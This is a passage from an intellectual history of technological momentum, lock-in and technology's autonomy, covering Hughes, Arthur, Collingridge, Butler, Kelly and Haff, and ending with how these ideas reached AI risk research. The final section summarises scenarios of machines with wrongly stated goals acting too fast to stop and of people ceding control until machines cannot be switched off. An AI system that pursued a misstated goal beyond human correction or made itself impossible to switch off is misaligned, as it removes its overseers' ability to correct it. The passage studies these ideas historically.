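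The claim that most major technologies would have arrived sooner or later has held up better. Many historians lost interest in it, but the evidence Clancy reviews leaves it plausible. Heilbroner's claim about markets has also largely held up. A historian who studies ten years of one workshop's history will find people arguing and choosing, but that doesn't show the workshop could have kept its old looms for fifty years while its rivals bought new ones. Allan Dafoe later tried to reconcile the two camps by considering such differences of scale, and Thomas Hughes thought a system's age also mattered.

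According to the publisher's summary of Smith and Leo Marx's collection, historians who look closely generally find that technologies are social products, "susceptible to democratic controls". The claim that technologies are social products has strong support, but it doesn't follow that they can be democratically controlled. Prices and arms races are also social products, and a single town or firm can rarely escape either by voting.

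## Hughes on large technical systems and technological momentum, 1969–1994

The American historian Thomas Hughes thought that people can redirect a technology much more easily while it is young. He first used the idea in a 1969 article on a German chemical firm, and later in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply in the United States, Britain and Germany. In *Technological Momentum* (1994), he offered it as an alternative to both determinism and the social construction of technology. He argued that society shapes a new technical system more than the system shapes society, but that the system's influence grows as it becomes large and established.

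### What a power system contains

Hughes studied large technical systems, which are networks of devices, firms, laws and skills that work and grow as a unit. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), he listed the parts of an electric power system, including turbines, high-voltage lines, utility management, university engineering departments, investment banks, regulators and public opinion.

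Hughes defined a system as everything the people running it control, and called the rest its environment. One of his examples was the Electric Bond and Share Company (EBASCO), which General Electric founded in 1905. EBASCO held shares in many American utilities and supplied them with finance, managers and engineers. Hughes counted a state regulator as part of this system if EBASCO greatly influenced the regulator's members, and as part of the environment if they were independent. On this definition, a company that captures its regulator, as some of the companies Winner described did, has enlarged its system. The boundary can be hard to find, though. Hughes was not sure EBASCO controlled its own system, and thought control came from agreement among EBASCO, General Electric and the utilities.

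*Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) says that Hughes divided a system's history into overlapping phases. Inventors develop a device and find engineers and backers, as Thomas Edison did for electric lighting. People then transfer it to other places, as when Edison's companies opened power stations in both London and New York in 1882. As the system grows, it accumulates equipment and organizations that give it momentum. It also acquires a style, a local character shaped by geography, law and culture. Hughes's 1987 essay *The Evolution of Large Technological Systems* divided the early phases more finely and added competition and consolidation.

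London and Chicago had different styles of electricity supply early in the twentieth century. Chicago had one system with a few large power stations. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies, so a Londoner might use different kinds of electricity at home and at the office. Hughes found that British engineers and equipment were as good as anyone's, and he attributed the difference to politics. From 1882 on, Parliament had passed laws to protect local authorities, which could not have regulated or bought a company whose lines crossed their boundaries.

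### Why utilities wanted different customers

Systems rarely grow evenly. Hughes called a component that holds back the rest of a system a "reverse salient", a military term for a stretch of an advancing front that has fallen behind. The magnetic compass became one in the nineteenth century, when shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron and later installed electric motors, both of which disturbed it. Guns were also gaining range, so a small error in a ship's heading could mean a wide miss. Elmer Sperry and other inventors solved the problem before the First World War with the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not affect.

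This pattern of one technique creating the need for another fits Ellul's account. But Hughes also looked at where the money for the next technique came from, which in this case was an arms race.

The component holding back an electricity company's growth might be its list of customers. Electricity is hard to store, so the company needs enough generators for the busiest hour, and many of them stand idle for the rest of the day. The load factor, which is the average load over a period divided by the highest load in that period, measures how well the company uses its generators.

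Suppose a small town uses electricity mostly for lighting. It draws 1,000 kilowatts from six to ten in the evening and 100 kilowatts for the other twenty hours. That makes 6,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 250 kilowatts, and a load factor of 25 per cent. If the generators cost $120 a day in interest and wear, each kilowatt-hour has to bring in 2 cents to cover that cost.

A mill then signs up for 600 kilowatts from seven in the morning to five in the afternoon. Sales double to 12,000 kilowatt-hours, but the peak is still 1,000 kilowatts because the mill closes before the lamps come on. The load factor rises to 50 per cent, and the cost of the generators falls to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. The company burns more coal but needs no new equipment, so it can offer the mill a low price and still profit from the sale.

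Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main utility, pursued streetcar lines and factories for this reason. London's small utilities had a low combined load factor, high costs and few users. Feenberg, in *Momentum*, likewise argues that grids grew to span continents because it is an advantage to serve areas whose demand varies through the day. A manager who signs contracts that each make sense on their own may end up running a regional grid without having planned one.

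### From ammonia to petrol

Hughes's original case of momentum began with fertilizer. Before the First World War, the chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure, and Carl Bosch turned it into an industrial process at the chemical firm BASF. In *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*, Stranges (1984) describes how hard this was. BASF's chemists tested 2,500 substances in about 6,500 experiments to find a cheap catalyst. Hydrogen made ordinary steel brittle at high pressure, so Bosch's engineers lined their converters with low-carbon steel and put small holes in the outer wall to let leaking hydrogen escape.

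BASF opened its first ammonia plant at Oppau in September 1913. During the war a blockade cut Germany off from imported nitrates, which it needed for explosives and fertilizer, and BASF built a second plant at Leuna. By November 1918 the two plants could make 620 tonnes of ammonia a day.

After the war BASF could make more ammonia than it could sell. It still had its expensive high-pressure equipment, and engineers, chemists and craftsmen who knew how to use it. Hughes notes that Bosch, who chaired the managing board, also had a personal interest in the process. He and his colleagues looked for other products they could make in the same way, beginning with methanol in the early 1920s. In 1925 and 1926 they took up a process for turning coal into petrol, which Friedrich Bergius had been developing since before the war, and fixed its main defects. Petrol became BASF's largest investment in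 research and development of the Weimar period.

By then BASF belonged to the chemical group I.G. Farben. Oil prices collapsed around 1930, leaving petrol from Leuna much more expensive than imports, and some of the group's directors wanted to give up. Hitler's government wanted fuel that no enemy could blockade. In December 1933 the government signed a ten-year contract guaranteeing I.G. Farben a price that covered its costs plus a profit. The Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* credits the hydrogenation works with keeping Germany fighting in the Second World War.

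The momentum came from BASF's plant, its staff and their skills, and the money it had already spent. Economists would object to including the money, because a cost that a firm can't recover should not affect what it does next, though the equipment and knowledge it bought reasonably can. Suppose a newcomer would have to spend 100 million marks before it could make methanol, while BASF would have to spend only 30 million because it already owned most of the equipment. If the project would earn 60 million after running costs, it would make sense for BASF but not for the newcomer. It would have been a mistake for either firm to spend more on petrol in 1931 just because so much had already gone into it.

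Hughes overstated the role of momentum when he wrote that it "swept" the firm into the Nazi system of economic self-sufficiency. Spare capacity explains why BASF wanted a customer for petrol, but the directors still chose to sign a contract with the Nazi government. If that government had not been preparing for war, the project might well have closed.

The United States had a similar surplus at Muscle Shoals in Alabama, where the government had started building a hydroelectric dam to power the production of nitrogen compounds for the war. The war ended before the nitrogen works were ready, and Hughes called the dam a solution looking for a problem. Henry Ford proposed an industrial complex along 75 miles of the river, but his opponents blocked it, and in 1933 the dam became the first part of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The dam made it likely that somebody would sell power from Muscle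 Shoals, but politics decided whether that would be Ford or a public agency.

People can also build momentum on purpose. Between 1945 and 1947, when others expected disarmament, General Leslie Groves enlarged the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, persuaded General Electric to run the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and founded new laboratories. Hughes thought Groves did this so that the system for producing atomic weapons would continue in peacetime.

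### Young systems and mature ones

EBASCO's history illustrates the shift Hughes described in 1994. Around 1900, utilities that supplied direct current had to switch to alternating current or lose to competitors. High city land prices later pushed new power stations out of town. By the 1920s, however, EBASCO shaped its surroundings more than they shaped it. It had as much capital and political influence as a large railway company, engineering schools trained students for it, and whole industries depended on its power.

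Hughes denied that he was a determinist and said he disagreed with Marx, White and Ellul. Determinists treat equipment such as generators and power lines as the cause and society as the effect. Hughes counted bankers, engineers and officials as part of the system, and they keep it going because their jobs and savings depend on it. He also thought that the balance of influence between technology and society changes as a system ages, which determinism does not allow for.

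Hughes believed that only a major historical event could break the momentum of a company like EBASCO, and that the Great Depression was one. Investors lost heavily on utility shares, and the public turned against the holding companies. In 1935 Congress barred them from combining utilities that were not physically adjacent. But Americans went on using more electricity, and the grids kept growing. The law broke the momentum of the holding companies but not that of electricity supply, so anyone making a claim about momentum has to specify the system.

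### Arthur's model of lock-in

EBASCO's managers worked hard to keep their system growing. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that a technology may be impossible to displace even when nobody is trying to protect it. Alfred Marshall had noticed in 1890 that if several competing firms all have increasing returns, the market will go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", as the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* recounts. Economists could not say which firm that would be. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, tackled this by following customers one at a time.

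In his model, two technologies, A and B, improve as more people adopt them. Two types of adopter, R and S, are equally common and arrive in random order. Each chooses whichever technology pays better at that moment and keeps it. If *x* people have already chosen A and *y* have chosen B, the payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | *a*₁ + *rx* | *b*₁ + *ry* |
| S-type | *a*₂ + *sx* | *b*₂ + *sy* |

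R-types initially prefer A, so *a*₁ is larger than *b*₁, and S-types initially prefer B, so *b*₂ is larger than *a*₂. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds *r* to its value for an R-type and *s* to its value for an S-type. An S-type therefore switches to A once A's lead, *x* − *y*, exceeds (*b*₂ − *a*₂)/*s*. An R-type switches to B once B's lead exceeds (*a*₁ − *b*₁)/*r*.

Suppose an R-type gets 10 + 2*x* from A and 5 + 2*y* from B, and an S-type gets 5 + 2*x* from A and 10 + 2*y* from B, where *x* and *y* are the numbers of people who have already adopted A and B. Either type will switch once the technology it initially favors less is at least three adopters ahead. If the first seven people arrive in the order R, S, R, R, S, R, R, and each follows their own preference, A's lead goes 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3. Five people now have A and two have B. The next S-type would get 15 from A and only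 14 from B, so she chooses A, although she would have chosen B at the start. Everyone after her chooses A too, and its lead keeps growing. Arthur called this lock-in. If the same people had arrived in a different order, B could have won.

If A needs a lead of *K* adopters to lock in and B needs a lead of *L*, the chance that A wins is *L*/(*K* + *L*). In the example both are 3, so each technology has an even chance, and lock-in takes nine adopters on average. If R-types liked A so much that B needed a lead of 6, A's chance would rise to two-thirds. An observer who knows everyone's preferences can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one.

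None of this happens if returns diminish, because each adopter then makes a technology less attractive to the next. As people build more hydroelectric plants, for example, they run out of good dam sites. Later adopters turn to whichever technology is behind, and in Arthur's model the two technologies each end up with about half the market.

The technology that wins under increasing returns need not be the better one. Suppose everybody gets 10 + *x* from A and 4 + 3*y* from B, where *x* and *y* are the numbers of people who have already adopted each. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone else. After ten adopters, A is worth 20 to the next person, but B would have been worth 34 if those ten had chosen it. Anyone who tries B alone gets only 4. A government could have persuaded the first adopter to choose B with a subsidy of just over 6. It would need more than 16 to persuade the eleventh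 and more than 106 to persuade the hundred-and-first.

Arthur assumed that nobody owns either technology. This is an important limit, because an owner of B could sell it at a loss until enough people had it and recover the money later. His paper met resistance, and according to IIASA, the research institute that had issued it, he rewrote it fourteen times over six years before it was accepted. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), repeats the 1983 paper's point that expectations can make lock-in worse, because people who expect A to win have another reason to choose it.

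### Was the typewriter keyboard a mistake?

Arthur's best-known example was the QWERTY keyboard. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the letters to stop the bars of his typewriter from jamming. Employers then bought QWERTY machines, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it. Arthur called it "manifestly inefficient for modern touch-typing" and cited a report that August Dvorak's 1932 layout was 35 per cent faster.

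Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak keyboard. Dvorak's supporters relied on a 1944 US Navy study, which reported large gains for typists who retrained on his keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis objected that the Navy had compared two groups of typists who were not comparable and had measured them differently. It tested the Dvorak group on the first and last days of training, but used averages of the first four days and the last four days for the QWERTY group, which made the QWERTY group's improvement look smaller.

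Earle Strong ran a more careful test for the US government in 1956. According to the encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, his typists needed 100 hours of retraining to type as fast on the Dvorak keyboard as they had on QWERTY. When he then trained them further alongside equally able QWERTY typists, the Dvorak group gained no advantage.

The objection removes Arthur's most famous case of a bad technology winning, but it doesn't refute his model, in which a good technology can lock in too. Liebowitz and Margolis also thought that people are right not to switch if the benefit is smaller than the cost of retraining. This is true of a typist deciding for herself, but it doesn't cover cases where switching would benefit everyone only if they all did it together.

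Arthur gave a simpler example, an island where drivers have to settle on one side of the road. Sweden drove on the left until September 1967, when the government moved the whole country to the right overnight, although voters had rejected the idea by a large majority in 1955. No driver could have made the change alone, and paying a few of them to try would have caused accidents. A government that is prepared to act for everyone at once can therefore end a lock-in that is very strong against individual choices.

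### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people could easily change it but can't foresee why they should. By the time they can see the need, he wrote, change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma* (2016)). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early designs are still changing, and that many effects appear only after a technology is in large-scale use. For example, a town council in 1905 could easily have kept cars off most of its streets, but it had no way of knowing that cars would lead to suburbs without shops.

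Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct later, because he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. For example, a utility that is unsure about future demand could build several small power stations that take two years each, rather than one large reactor that takes ten. If demand falls short, as it did for the Tennessee Valley Authority, the utility can stop after the second station. But small stations may produce more expensive electricity, and if demand grows as expected, the utility will have paid extra for nothing.

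The dilemma does not always hold. Doctors warned about leaded petrol while it was still new, and General Motors went ahead anyway. People may know of a danger early and still fail to act because those who could change course have a reason not to.

### Measuring momentum

In *Networks of Power*, Hughes described momentum in physical terms, as a mass of machines and organizations with "a perceptible rate of growth or velocity". Momentum can't explain why a system survived if the only evidence of momentum is that the system survived. Physicists avoid this problem because they can measure a ball's mass and velocity before it hits anything, but Hughes's momentum is still a metaphor until someone says how to measure the mass.

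A researcher could estimate momentum in advance from the value of equipment that has no other use, its remaining years of service, and the number of people whose skills have little use elsewhere. Another good measure would be the subsidy needed to persuade the next customer to choose something else, as in Arthur's model. At least one of Hughes's other concepts has proved measurable, since Dedehayir and Mäkinen studied reverse salients in personal computers by comparing the capacities of different components.

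Such estimates should cover systems that declined as well as those that lasted. Sovacool and colleagues think theories of large technical systems may pay too little attention to conflict and failure, and they add later phases in which people reorganize a system, challenge it or let it decline. American streetcar companies, one of their examples, had about 45,000 miles of track in 1917, and nearly all of it was gone by the 1960s, so size alone is a poor measure of momentum.

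British coal, another of their examples, suggests that the remaining life of the equipment is a better measure. Coal still produced about two-fifths of Britain's electricity in 2012, yet the last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024. A carbon tax, pollution rules, and competition from gas and wind were enough to bring this about, without a war or depression. Most of the stations dated from the 1960s and 1970s, so their owners had little to lose by closing them. Anyone judging by coal's market share in 2012 would have expected it to last a long time. If remaining life is the better measure, China will find it much harder to close its coal-fired stations, most of which opened after 2005.

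## Technology as an evolving quasi-organism, 1863–2014

While Hughes took the idea of momentum from physics, other writers compared technology to a living thing, beginning soon after Darwin explained how living things evolve. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Samuel Butler, a young Englishman raising sheep in New Zealand, obtained a copy of *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived there. In June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

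Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, following the plants and the animals. He wrote that watches had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day replace them. In his account, usefulness to people played the role for machines that natural selection played for animals. Machines could not breed, but people built, fed and repaired them. Butler expected people to become the machines' domestic animals, and he thought the machines would treat people kindly because machines could not continue without human help. He closed by calling for war on every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people had already become slaves.

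The letter is partly a joke, but it describes a serious mechanism, which Butler developed in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The Erewhonians have destroyed every machine less than 271 years old, because a scholar convinced them that machines would otherwise take over. The scholar admits that machines have only the "germ" of a reproductive system, but he points out that red clover needs bumblebees to reproduce. The bee visits the flower for nectar, not to breed clover. Similarly, a mill owner buys a better loom because it will pay for itself, and a mechanic looks after it for his wages. Machines can therefore multiply without anyone wanting a world full of them, because the people who help them multiply profit from doing so.

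A second Erewhonian scholar replies that machines are extra limbs, so a man with a spade has a longer forearm. He loses the argument in Butler's novel, but the two views are compatible. A tractor makes a farmer more capable, and a country that relies on tractors for its food can't safely give them up.

### Hammers, thorns and logic circuits

In Darwin's theory, individuals vary, offspring inherit their parents' traits, and some traits lead to more offspring than others. A theory of technical evolution therefore has to explain where new designs come from, how they pass from one device to the next, and who or what selects among them.

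The historian George Basalla offered such a theory in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988). The review *books* (2012) lists the theory's four main concepts as diversity, continuity, novelty and selection. To illustrate diversity, Basalla cited Marx's surprise at learning that Birmingham produced five hundred kinds of hammer. Continuity, the counterpart of inheritance, comes from makers' habit of starting with existing things. Farmers on the American prairies, for example, had little timber for fences, so many planted hedges of a thorny tree called the Osage orange. In 1868 Michael Kelly patented a wire fence with metal thorns, an early form of barbed wire. People select among the variants for reasons that can include fashion and play as well as need.

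W. Brian Arthur, who had modelled lock-in, thought small variations could not explain the most important inventions. For example, no series of adjustments turns a piston engine into a jet engine. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), he argued that inventors make new technologies by combining existing ones. The jet engine's inventors combined a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, and their engine then became a component of other technologies.

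Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak had tested the idea on a computer. Their program started with one simple logic circuit, combined circuits at random and kept any that met an item on a list of needs. After about 250,000 steps it had produced some complicated circuits, including, in several runs, one that could add eight-digit binary numbers. When Arthur and Polak removed the simpler needs from the list, the complicated circuits did not appear, because the program no longer kept the intermediate parts. The experiment supports the claim that combination can build complex devices out of simple ones. But Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs, and outside the computer, people also have to supply them.

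Brey (2008), in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, notes that people normally attribute artifacts to a designer's intelligence, and asks whether theories such as Basalla's are truly evolutionary. An engineer can reject a hundred bad designs on paper, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they help. This makes technical change faster and less wasteful than biological change, but it doesn't rule out selection among the designs people build.

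The unit of selection is a harder problem. A hammer has no offspring, but people copy its design, and hammer designs vary and compete. Firms also compete, and some fail. But there is only one worldwide technical system, and it has never reproduced, so natural selection can't have shaped it as a whole the way it shaped animals' bodies.

### Kelly's technium

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, called that single worldwide system the technium in *What Technology Wants* (2010), and he included laws and works of art in it as well as machines. In Radiolab's *What Does Technology Want?* (2010), Kelly agreed that a spoon wants nothing, but said that all technologies together have a very slight autonomy. He compared the technium's "wants" to the way a plant leans towards the light without thinking.

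Kelly also mentioned the biologist Niles Eldredge, who studies trilobites, a group of extinct sea animals, and collects cornets. Eldredge had drawn family trees for both, and the trees looked roughly alike. The resemblance is weaker than it appears, because a cornet maker can copy a valve from a rival's instrument, while a trilobite could not inherit an eye from an unrelated species. Eldredge later stressed how much such borrowing complicates these trees.

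Kelly's main argument is that technology would develop in much the same order if history ran again. In *Convergence*, a chapter of the book, Kelly (2010) offers three kinds of evidence: simultaneous inventions, similar sequences of invention on separate continents, and modern improvements that people find hard to stop. The sequences are his most original evidence. The archaeologist John Troeng had listed 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which they appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical orders. Twenty-two also arose in the Americas, and including that region lowered the correlation to 0.85.

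These figures are impressive, but part of the agreement was unavoidable, since people need blades before they can make axes and thread before they can make cloth. The list also omits everything people invented in only one region, so it can't show how far the regions differed.

Kelly answers that some sequences have no obvious cause, such as pottery always coming before metalwork. That example seems to be wrong, because people near Lake Superior hammered native copper into knives and spear points thousands of years before anyone there made pots. Kelly's claim would be stronger if he limited it to smelting, which needs the kind of heat that potters had learned to produce. He also argues that poor countries can't skip stages, because wherever mobile phones spread, copper telephone lines follow. But in India the number of fixed lines roughly halved between 2007 and 2020, while hundreds of millions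 of people bought mobile phones.

### Six teams and one formula

Kelly claims only that the general idea of an invention is inevitable. He cites a list of 23 people who made incandescent bulbs before Edison, using different filaments, shapes and voltages. The inventor Danny Hillis told him that of ten thousand people who might think of the same invention, perhaps one would get the public to adopt it. In 7x7's *Wired Co-Founder Kevin Kelly on What Technology Wants*, Kelly said that human cloning and brain implants were inevitable but their timing was not.

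Even if inventions converge, people may use them differently, as one of Kelly's own examples shows. During the Second World War, six teams of physicists in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently found a formula for calculating whether a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself. Secrecy kept most of them from learning of the others' work. Four teams treated the formula only as theory, while two used it in their experiments, and one of those two later built a bomb.

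The wheel is another example. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but archaeologists have found no carts there, probably because people had no horses or oxen to pull them. Rivalry can also make uses converge. The formula had been available to Soviet physicists for years, but the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb only in 1949, after another country had acquired the weapon.

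### Does technology want cobalt?

The writer Evgeny Morozov reviewed Kelly's book harshly in *A Severe Maverick Complex* (2011). He thought Kelly had taken the idea of autonomous technology from Winner and Ellul and added only the biology, which explained nothing. He objected that Kelly had not shown that technology evolves by variation, selection and retention, and had argued instead from a supposed trend towards complexity and diversity, which few biologists accept.

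Morozov's example was the QWERTY keyboard, which he said had beaten a better layout because it came first and had more influential backers. The example was poor because the evidence that the Dvorak layout is better is weak, but he was right that a device can survive because of who supports it. Even Boing Boing's friendly review, *Kevin Kelly's WHAT TECHNOLOGY WANTS* (2010), said Kelly had underestimated monopolies and companies that capture their regulators.

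Morozov also objected that talk of technology's wants excuses particular people from responsibility. Thousands of children in Congo and Zambia were mining cobalt for phone batteries, and he asked whether technology or certain businesses wanted this.

Steven Johnson, who writes about innovation and appeared with Kelly on Radiolab, gave the best defence of the word "want". He argued that eyes evolved separately in many lines of animals although nothing was aiming at them, and that biologists need some way to describe that tendency. Morozov himself grants that most people accept talk of a market "wanting" something that none of its participants wants. This way of talking is useful when the result would be much the same whoever took part. Householders wanted to read after dark and factory owners wanted a night shift, and either motive would have led someone to develop electric light.

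A reader can test such a statement by restating it in terms of the people involved and checking whether anything is lost. Very little is lost in the electric light example, and the cobalt claim becomes more informative because it now includes battery makers looking for the lowest price and families who need a child's wages. The restatement also suggests remedies, such as requiring battery makers to find out who dug the ore. The word "wants" can summarize people's incentives, but it doesn't add another cause.

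### Haff's six rules

The American geologist Peter Haff reached a similar view without relying on evolution. *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (Haff, 2014) describes the technosphere, which consists of the world's energy, transport and financial networks, its governments, cities and farms, and the people who belong to them. In his account, nobody designed the technosphere, but it extracts energy, uses it to maintain itself and its parts, and tends to resist interference. Haff tried to use general facts about size and organization to work out what this implies for people.

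Under his first rule, inaccessibility, a large system can't act directly on its small parts. Someone who reaches for one cell of a leaf picks up the whole leaf. An insurance company therefore deals with a customer through letters and salesmen, which the customer notices more than the system behind them. Under the rule of impotence, most people can't in turn significantly change a large system. An agency that altered its policy after every complaint could not do its job. The rule of reciprocity combines the two, so that people can interact directly only with things of roughly their own size.

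Haff allows that small events and individuals can sometimes affect large systems. In 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into a tree, and the failure spread until 50 million people had no electricity. A few people, such as Gandhi, have also changed large systems they opposed.

Haff's rules are less informative about people who organize. A single car worker could not influence General Motors, but the strikers of 1970 acted on the company's own scale. If systems of similar size can affect each other, as Haff says, his rules give people a reason to form unions and parties as well as a reason to feel powerless.

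The rule of control comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. To control a system that faces *N* kinds of disturbance, a controller needs at least *N* effective responses. Naval engineers design a ship so that one captain can manage it, but nobody designed the technosphere that way. This is a good argument that no person or office could steer all of it. Controlling one part is much easier, and governments carried out the Montreal Protocol without having to run the chemical industry. One response can also deal with several disturbances, so simply counting the disturbances may exaggerate the difficulty.

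Under the rule of performance, most people have to do some work that keeps the system going, such as holding a job, paying taxes or raising children. Haff thinks few can refuse, because people depend on the system for food and water. About ten million people lived on earth before large-scale technology, compared with 7.2 billion in 2014. He also cites an estimate that fertilizer made by the Haber-Bosch process supplies about 40 per cent of the protein people eat.

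### Why the system feeds people

Haff's last rule, provision, is that the technosphere must give most people an environment in which they can survive and do their work. Just as a railway must keep its tracks level and its wheel bearings greased for trains to run, a working economy must supply its workers with food, clean water, medicine and tools, and some time and money to spend as consumers. Provision and performance reinforce each other. For example, people who bought smartphones wanted apps, and others found work writing them.

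This is the most reassuring of the six rules, but it does not guarantee that people will be provided for. Haff calls his rules minimal requirements for a system that lasts. A society that stops feeding its farmers will soon have no harvest, but the rule does not ensure that anyone will notice in time, and Haff thinks that climate change or unrecycled waste could cause the technosphere to fail. A body reliably looks after its cells because animals whose bodies did not do so left fewer offspring. The technosphere has not gone through this kind of selection. When provision works, it is because employers want healthy workers, voters want clean water and farmers want to sell their grain.

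The rule also covers only "most humans", and only as far as the system needs them, so it offers nothing to people whose work nobody needs. Butler had likewise made kind treatment depend on the machines' need for people, and he thought people would try to end that need themselves because machines that could make other machines would serve their interests.

Even people whose work is essential may get very little if they are easy to replace. Sugar planters in the eighteenth-century Caribbean could not produce anything without enslaved workers, yet many worked them to death because they could buy others from the next ship. After Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, replacements became much harder to get, and some planters began giving pregnant women lighter work.

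## How these ideas reached AI risk research, 1949–2019

In August 1949 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers, to warn him that manufacturers would soon be able to run assembly lines with very few people. Wiener feared that automatic machines would worsen working conditions by making workers easy to replace. A year later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions.

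AI risk researchers have since expressed fears much like those of Wiener, Ellul and Mumford, but the similarity doesn't establish influence. For that, a historian needs a citation, a quotation, an acknowledgement, or a person who worked in both fields.

### Wiener on learning machines and human cogs

Wiener also wrote an essay, "The Machine Age", for the *New York Times* in 1949. Heystee quotes its warning that machines that learn from experience might come to defy human purposes: "the genii in the bottle will not willingly go back in the bottle". The newspaper did not print the essay, and extracts appeared only in 2013, so it can have influenced very few people before then.

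Wiener published a more careful version of the warning in *Science* in 1960. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play draughts better than he did. Wiener argued that such machines might act faster than people could follow, so a machine with the wrong goal might do its damage before anyone noticed. People should therefore make sure that they had given it the purpose "which we really desire". Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and produces only what people have put into it. He was right that machines have no will, but Wiener's argument assumes only that a machine's purpose is badly stated and that it acts too quickly to be stopped. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quoted the 1960 warning in *Human Compatible* (2019), so this line of influence is well documented.

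Wiener's other warning was about organizations. The Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle had reviewed one of Wiener's books in *Le Monde* and imagined a machine that could govern a country. Wiener answered in 1950 that the machines of the day were too crude to take over. He worried more that rulers would use machines to control everyone else, or would govern by methods as indifferent to people as those a machine might devise. He described armies, corporations and large laboratories as machines of flesh and blood that use people as "cogs and levers and rods".

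Wiener's idea of a corporation that uses its staff as cogs is very close to Mumford's megamachine, and Mumford praised him for it. But Russell took up the problem of a single machine with the wrong objective, which an engineer can try to solve. Such a corporation is harder to fit into a computer science research programme.

### Weizenbaum and the computer that came just in time

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, drew more openly and heavily on the older critics. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by rephrasing what people typed as questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should keep certain decisions for themselves even if computers become able to make them.

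Weizenbaum's chapter on tools draws on Mumford's claim that the clock, not the steam engine, was the key machine of the industrial age. His last chapter quotes Horkheimer's *Eclipse of Reason*. He also repeated Mumford's remark that it sometimes matters when a member of the scientific establishment says what humanists have been saying for ages.

Weizenbaum's most original argument concerns dependence on computers. He agreed with the common view that computers had arrived just in time to handle the growing paperwork of governments, banks and armies, but thought they had also saved these institutions from having to change. A welfare office with too many claims to process by hand, for example, could either simplify its rules or keep them and buy a computer. Once it has bought the computer and added more rules, it can no longer do without the machine. On this account, society could have survived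 without computers but came to need them by organizing itself around them. A year later, Winner described the same kind of adjustment as reverse adaptation.

Weizenbaum added that nobody understood many of the largest programs, because teams had patched them for years and the original programmers had left. He quoted Wiener's warning that people might not understand a machine's behaviour until long after it had acted, and said this had already happened.

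John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, reviewed the book under the title "An Unreasonable Book" and complained that its moralizing was "vehement and vague". The criticism is fair for some of the chapters on what computers should never do. The argument about dependence is more precise, since a historian could check whether offices that bought computers late simplified their rules in the meantime.

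### Kaczynski, Kurzweil and Joy

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. In 1995 he offered to stop if a major publication printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and the *Washington Post* printed it that September.

Kaczynski took much of his view of technology from Ellul. The political theorist Sean Fleming established this in 2021 using archival papers, including footnotes that Kaczynski had left out of the published manifesto. Fleming also found that some apparent influences were coincidences. Readers had noticed similarities to Mumford, but Kaczynski did not read Mumford until after he had sent the manifesto to the newspapers.

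A few paragraphs of the manifesto are about intelligent machines. Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions gave better results. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complicated for people to make, and by then people would depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. He did not expect people to hand over power deliberately, or machines to seize it. If people kept control instead, he expected a small elite to run the large systems and no longer need everyone else's work.

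Kaczynski's argument about drift does not justify his crimes, and it is incomplete. A society can pay to stay able to do without a machine, as airlines do when they make pilots practise flying by hand. He would have needed to show that people stop paying for this, perhaps because competitors who don't pay have lower costs.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who was optimistic about intelligent machines, quoted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read it there before he noticed that Kaczynski had written it. He reprinted it in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but still thought he had to answer the argument.

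Joy therefore brought an idea with roots in Ellul to a large audience of engineers. But he spent most of the essay on a different danger, that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that copy themselves, and that a few people could use them to kill millions. He proposed that scientists give up some kinds of research altogether. The proposal had little effect on policy. Frodeman (2019) wrote that there was still no senator or Washington think tank that wanted to freeze funding for AI research while assessing the risks.

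### Dafoe's missing mechanism

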